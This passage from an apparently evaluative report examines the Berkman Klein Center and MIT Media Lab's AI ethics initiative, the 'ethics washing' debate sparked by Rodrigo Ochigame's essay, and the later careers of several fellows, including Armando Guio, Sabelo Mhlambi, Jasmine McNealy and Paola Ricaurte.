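Ito resigned from MIT in 2019 after revelations about his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking of minors. He had accepted Epstein's money for the Media Lab and for his own venture funds. He also gave up a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and a seat on the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the Initiative's funders. The Media Lab received annual grants for 2017 and 2018, and the Center received them for 2017 through 2019. The scandal may have contributed to this difference, but the evaluators do not connect the two.

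That December, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group, published an essay about the Initiative and the wider field, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), in The Intercept. Ochigame accused technology companies of ethics washing, or promoting "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would stop them from selling controversial products. In Ochigame's account, companies may accept mild regulation, such as a requirement to test face recognition for bias, but they oppose a ban.

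Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Media Lab's membership in the Partnership on AI, a group founded by Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon. In 2018 the Partnership was preparing a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of pretrial risk assessments. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the tools altogether and objected that the draft treated the tools' flaws as technical problems. They urged Ito to leave the group. Ito agreed in a private message that its members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed. Ochigame also describes a meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed how AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Neither man responded to requests for comment.

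These first-hand accounts quote internal messages and make a strong case that the Media Lab lent its name to an industry group whose work its director doubted. Access Now expressed similar doubts when it left the Partnership in 2020, saying that it had not seen the group change its member companies' attitudes.

The essay contains much less about the Center. Ochigame names it as co-host of the fund and criticizes the fund's choice of a former Google policy lead as director, but reports no message or meeting from inside the Center. The essay also does not trace any of Epstein's money to the Initiative. Zittrain had questioned the usual ethical debate about risk assessments in a paper with Ito and others, and he signed the Massachusetts letter. Its signers asked legislators to study the tools more carefully, a milder position than Ochigame's.

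The Center had close contact with companies. In January 2018 it took eight people to Facebook's headquarters for three days to discuss the company's policies on harmful speech. Staff from the Center and the Media Lab also attended a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg that year, before he testified to Congress, to give their views on AI and content moderation. The Center presented this access as a way to learn how companies make decisions and to advise them. The access could also have made researchers reluctant to criticize their hosts, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

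One of the visitors to Facebook was Elettra Bietti, then a doctoral student at Harvard Law School and now at Northeastern University's law school. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that companies were using the language of ethics to argue against regulation. But she thought some critics had made the opposite mistake, which she called ethics bashing. They equated ethics with company ethics boards and voluntary codes, and so dismissed moral philosophy too. Bietti sees ethics as a way of reasoning about which policies are right, which can support a ban as easily as a voluntary code.

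Her paper is dated 1 December 2019, before Ochigame's essay came out, so it answers the general charge but not his specific evidence. Their views partly overlap, because Ochigame conceded that some work on AI ethics was useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences. The academic collection *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) later reprinted his essay. Harcourt (2026) warned in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that people can use criticism of AI to avoid responsibility for the values and behavior that AI systems pick up from them.

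The evaluation contains evidence for both sides. The grant to the ACLU of Massachusetts, whose campaign contributed to eight local bans on face surveillance, is hard to explain if the Initiative existed only to fend off regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received $235,000 and helped win a New York City law that makes police disclose their surveillance technology. Ochigame wanted legal restrictions of these kinds. However, advocacy groups received only about 5% of the Initiative's money, and most of the changes that grantees reported at companies were ones the companies could accept, such as bias tests and better advertising policies.

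## What fellows from law, the humanities and the social sciences went on to do

In its 2025–26 fellowship call, the Berkman Klein Center describes an alumni network of more than 500 fellows who have advanced in academia or gone to work in government, technology, social impact and the arts. The Center does not say how many fellows took each route, or how many were already on it when they arrived. Neither the Center nor anyone else appears to have published a survey of former fellows.

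The Berkman Klein Center's online directory, *Alumni*, is the nearest thing to a record of what former fellows went on to do. It lists them alongside faculty, staff and students, and some of its short biographies date from the person's time at the Center. Jennifer Shkabatur's entry, for instance, still describes her as a doctoral candidate and a fellow at the "Berkman Center", a name the Center dropped in 2016. The directory is therefore a poor guide to where former fellows work now, though it would be a good list of people to look up.

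The Berkman Klein Center's *Fellowship Reflections* contains statements from 27 people, most of whom praise the warmth and variety of the community. Three had finished only their first semester. Emad Khazraee, an assistant professor of information at Kent State University when he became a fellow in 2017, wrote that learning about research outside universities "actually made me change my career path". He is the only one of the 27 who says this outright, and he does not say what career he changed to. The Center chose these statements to inform applicants, so they are unlikely to include one from a disappointed fellow.

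### Eighteen fellows from 2018–19

Following a fixed group of fellows is a fairer test than listing successful alumni. In the summer of 2018, the Center's interns interviewed 18 of the fellows who were about to start. The Berkman Klein Center (2018) had named 20 fellows for that year, plus one in journalism, so the interviews cover all but three of the class. They are friendly and promotional, but they are useful as evidence because the fellows described their plans before anybody knew how the year would turn out.

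The interviews and an overview by one of the interns, Borneman's *Journeys to BKC* (2018), give a rough idea of each person's background:

- Two were lawyers: Armando Guio Español and Jasmine McNealy, who also had a doctorate in mass communication.
- Six came from the social sciences, the humanities or design. They were Padmashree Gehl Sampath (trade and development), Hyunjin Seo (communication), Velislava Hillman (young people and media), Paola Ricaurte Quijano (linguistics), Nick-Brie Guarriello (film studies) and Mindy Seu (design).
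- Four had technical training: Lily Hu, Momin Malik, Sabelo Mhlambi and Amy Zhang.
- The other six worked in business, media or digital rights, or their training is unclear.

The fellows' subjects ranged from protest movements to music and video games, and few of them worked mainly on AI. Some of the technical fellows were already moving towards the humanities. Hu, a doctoral student in applied mathematics, argued that computer scientists need philosophers because what people owe one another has to be studied, not left to intuition. Malik, who worked with statistical models, was interested in the history of science.

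At least four of the 18 went on to work on AI ethics or governance: Guio, Mhlambi, McNealy and Ricaurte. These four stand out because of their later work, so their careers can show how a fellowship might have helped but not how often it does. The class is also not a random sample of the Center's fellows, since it covers one year, when the Center was running the Initiative and interest in AI ethics was growing quickly.

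### From privacy law to national AI policy

Guio qualified as a lawyer in Colombia and worked on privacy and data protection. He took a master's in law at Harvard in 2015–16, where he met many people from the Center. He then gave legal advice on privacy and took a second master's, in public policy, at Oxford. He said in an interview that AI and robotics had made him more interested in how privacy law might change (Kanchinadam, 2018, *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Armando Guio-Espanol*).

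Guio planned to focus his fellowship on young people. Europeans had been debating a minimum age of 16 for services such as Facebook, and he suspected that nobody had good evidence for that number. He worried that similar rules in Latin America would keep poor teenagers away from technology they needed to learn in order to find work. He wanted to collect data on this and hoped to create a Latin American version of Digital Asia Hub, the Center's offshoot in Hong Kong.

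A little over a year after the fellowship, Guio drafted an ethical framework for AI for the Colombian government as a consultant to CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2020), its policy program then brought experts together to review the draft, with a focus on young people, the subject Guio had worked on as a fellow. The document, Guío Español's *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2021), is a discussion paper, and he noted in it that it did not represent the official views of the government or the bank.

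The same contacts led to more work for Guio. He was a key designer of Colombia's AI Expert Mission, a group of specialists whose advice was meant to shape public projects on AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2022) traces the Mission to the same policy program that had reviewed his draft. He is now executive director of the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers, a coalition of more than 100 academic institutions that the Center helped to found. The network is similar to the Latin American hub he had wanted.

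Guio may already have been in the field when his fellowship began. The Center dates his work on AI governance to his time as a master's student, two years before the fellowship. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Against the Odds* (2025), Guio counts eight years in regional AI policymaking, which would put the start in about 2017. His profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Armando Guio-Espanol*, credits him with designing Colombia's first AI strategy. Colombia adopted a national policy on AI in November 2019, months after his fellowship, so he may have been working on it during the fellowship or earlier.

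He was probably a specialist in a neighboring subject who had already begun moving into AI, rather than a general lawyer whom the fellowship turned into an AI expert. But the Center's staff reviewed his draft, supported the Mission he designed, and had helped create the network he now runs. Those things probably would not all have happened if he had spent 2018–19 at a law firm in Bogotá.

### An engineer who turned to ethics

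Of the four, Mhlambi, a computer scientist, changed direction the most. At the mapping company Mapbox, he had moved map drawing from specialized graphics processors to ordinary servers, which cut the cost to about a seventh. In *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Sabelo Mhlambi*, he told Weil (2018) that he wanted to find out whether the same approach would make machine learning cheap enough for people in poorer countries. His other project was a system for Android phones to exchange messages without the internet.

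These were plans to write software, although they involved some ethics. Mhlambi thought AI systems might be biased partly because so few people in Africa and other poorer regions could afford to build them. He had also grown up with ubuntu, an African philosophy he summarized as the idea that each person has a debt to society.

Ubuntu soon became Mhlambi's main subject, and he founded Bantucracy, an organization concerned with ubuntu ethics and technology. By then he was also a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, where he proposed an ethical framework for governing AI, according to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Sabelo Mhlambi*. In 2021 he won a Stanford fellowship for a project on AI ethics and policy in sub-Saharan Africa (Stanford CCSRE, *Sabelo Mhlambi*). He later founded Bhala, a startup that builds language software for African languages. *Sabelo Mhlambi*, a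 profile by TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, lists the risks of large language models among his current interests, including their possible use in chemical and biological weapons.

The year at Berkman Klein may well have given him time to turn an idea he had grown up with into a research subject. But he spent four years in fellowships, at Berkman Klein, the Carr Center and Stanford, and nobody can say which mattered most. For a while one fellowship led to another instead of to a permanent job, and he could fall back on skills that most historians and lawyers lack.

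He became interested in the Center after he happened to meet one of its fellows, Nathan Freitas, at a conference on offline networks.

### Two professors who kept their jobs

McNealy's case suggests that a fellowship can be useful without changing much. The University of Florida's *Jasmine McNealy Selected as 2018-19 Berkman Klein Center Fellow* records that she was already an attorney and an assistant professor there when the Center chose her. She had been publishing on privacy and deceptive email for ten years. At the Center, she planned to study how local groups teach people about surveillance and how to resist it.

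She held two other fellowships in the same year, one at Data & Society for a project on the same subject and a non-resident one at Stanford, which Stanford PACS's *Jasmine McNealy* lists. If the year helped her career, some combination of the three fellowships was responsible.

McNealy is still at the University of Florida, now as a full professor, but her subject has changed. Of the publications listed on the university's page *Jasmine McNealy*, none from before 2019 mentions AI in its title. Several from 2020 onwards do, including a 2022 chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* and a 2025 publication on rural communities and AI policy. She was a senior fellow in technology policy at Mozilla in 2023, and she directs a research hub that runs a workshop on AI policy in rural areas.

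The fellowship may have drawn McNealy towards AI, but the timing is just as consistent with a wider change in privacy scholarship. As companies and governments began to use AI on personal data, a privacy scholar who stayed in the same field would have had to write about it. In her statement for the Center, McNealy called the fellowship "a year of immersion" in discussions about technology, law and society, and did not credit it with a new career.

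Ricaurte's path is similar, though she has become much better known. She had studied journalism and Latin American studies and earned a doctorate in linguistics, and she was already a professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, according to Meisenzahl and Chen's *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Paola Ricuarte Quijano* (2019). She had also been a digital rights activist. She still teaches at the same university and is now a faculty associate of the Center.

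Since the fellowship, she has co-founded the Feminist AI Research Network, whose Latin American and Caribbean hub she leads, and joined expert groups on AI connected with UNESCO and the OECD. *Time* magazine included her in its 2025 list of influential people in AI, according to the A+ Alliance's *Our fa+ir colleague is on TIME's TIME100 AI of 2025*. In 2026 she was the only person from Latin America among the eight experts at a Vatican conference on AI and human dignity, according to González (2026).

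Ricaurte does not seem to have needed the Center to get started. She brought a critical view of technology and power with her, and demand for that view grew enormously after 2019. The fellowship may have helped her find an international audience, and she remembers it warmly as a "hive mind" in which a person's ideas expand. But she made the *Time* list seven years after the fellowship began, and she did a great deal in between.

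Still, these two careers are encouraging for someone thinking of changing fields, because neither woman retrained as an engineer or left her university. One applied her knowledge of privacy law to AI, and the other applied what she knew about media and inequality. Their university posts let them do this gradually.

### A more technical intake

The Berkman Klein Center now takes a larger share of its fellows from technical fields than it did when the Initiative began. The table below covers the new fellows it announced for 2017–18 and the two groups it announced in 2026. It classifies them by the training or work in their short biographies, not by their projects, so a computer scientist who studies religion counts as technical. The last category includes people with both technical and non-technical backgrounds, such as Aaron Alva, and anyone whose background is unclear.

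| Training or work | 2017–18 | Spring 2026 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Social sciences | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanities, arts and media | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy and nonprofit work | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Computer science, engineering and other technical fields | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Both, or unclear | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 15 |

Clearly non-technical people made up 13 of the 20 fellows in 2017–18, or 65%, and nine of the 29 in the two 2026 groups, or 31%. Some of these classifications are debatable, but if all the mixed and unclear cases counted as non-technical, the share would still fall, from 80% to 62%. The groups are small, and the years in between could look different. Still, the change fits the Center's recent turn to technical research.

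The number of non-technical fellows working on AI has not fallen, however. In 2017–18 there were three: Jenn Halen, a political scientist; Nathan Kaiser, a lawyer practicing in Greater China; and Doaa Abu-Elyounes, who was writing a law doctorate on algorithms in criminal justice. There were four in spring 2026 and five that autumn, because almost everyone's project by then involved AI. A sociologist who wants to study AI might have a better chance of a fellowship than before, though one with a project like j. Wahutu's in 2017, on genocide and the media, would have more trouble fitting in.

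Among the recent fellows who are lawyers, Alva is studying how regulators could enforce the European Union's AI Act in ways that give companies a reason to develop AI responsibly. Akriti Gaur, a constitutional lawyer who has worked at Yale and the European Court of Human Rights, is studying AI agents in politics. She is concerned that people will come to rely on them, and that power will pass from public institutions to the companies that own the agents.

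Two projects on religion and AI depend on knowledge that few computer scientists have. David Zvi Kalman, a historian of religion and technology, planned to develop Jewish responses to AI and to write a book on how religious communities try to keep up with technology. Danielle Canty, an attorney in the autumn group, is working on what should happen when prayers, sermons or other sacred expression become data that an AI system can copy. She is starting with Christian communities in Black America.

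Some of the technical fellows are working on governance too. Stephen Casper, who researches safeguards for AI systems and has written for the *International AI Safety Report*, is studying the technical problems that new governance institutions will face. Jeffrey Snover, the retired engineer who invented PowerShell, a tool for managing computers, has a project closer to philosophy or linguistics. Snover thinks that advocates of speed, advocates of safety and skeptics often use the same words differently, and is working on a kind of dictionary that would let a journalist or policymaker check whether the three camps really disagree.

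So a lawyer or philosopher at the Center may find engineers working on the same questions. This could help collaboration, but it also stiffens competition, since applicants from the humanities can no longer assume that the ethical and political projects will go to people with their training.

Alva, Gaur, Kalman and Casper were all working on technology, most of them on AI, before they came. Of the five, Snover seems to have moved furthest from earlier work. The spring appointments ended only in August and the autumn fellows have just started, so it is too early to say what any of them will do next.

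### Would they have succeeded anyway?

The Center tries to choose people who are likely to do well. Rebecca Tabasky said in the Berkman Center's 2015 study that the program attracts "natural leaders", and that staff look for people who are as thoughtful as the famous names in the field but not yet discovered. If staff choose well, former fellows will have impressive careers whether or not the fellowship helps them. This selection effect makes it hard to judge the fellowship's influence from its alumni's careers.

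The possibility that fellows would have advanced without the fellowship is strongest for McNealy and Ricaurte, who had secure posts and published or campaigned on closely related subjects before 2018. Universities promote productive professors with or without a year at Harvard. The same doubt applies to Guio, who had degrees from Harvard and Oxford, and to the value of the Center's name, since an employer impressed by the fellowship might also have been impressed by the rest of the CV.

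Selection explains less about the particular directions these careers took. Talent does not explain why Guio worked with the Center's own policy program and then ran a network the Center had helped to found, though talent might have made him a successful policy adviser anywhere. The 2015 study gives an older example, Rebecca MacKinnon, who became a fellow in the early 2000s soon after leaving CNN. She and another fellow, Ethan Zuckerman, created Global Voices, an international blogging project that had 1,400 writers by 2015. MacKinnon went on to work in internet policy and returned to the Center as a fellow in 2026. Contacts are therefore the best-supported possible benefit of a fellowship, but the evidence comes from a few cases that are easy to find because they worked out well.

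There is also some evidence, mostly from fellows' own accounts, that time and encouragement are valuable. Primavera De Filippi, who studied blockchain, said in 2015 that she would not have had the courage to pursue the subject without the Center's support. Ellery Biddle, who came from nonprofits and journalism, said that teaching had never seemed realistic until the fellowship. Neither was talking about AI, and seeing new possibilities doesn't necessarily lead to a new job. None of the four careers offers a clear test of whether fellows gain from producing a piece of public work or from practice with engineers.

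Some of the applicants the Center turned away must have been about as promising as those it accepted. Using its own files, the Center could follow both groups for five years and count how many were working on AI governance, which would give a reasonable estimate of what the fellowship adds. It could also look at people who declined an offer, although many of them presumably did so because they had a better option.
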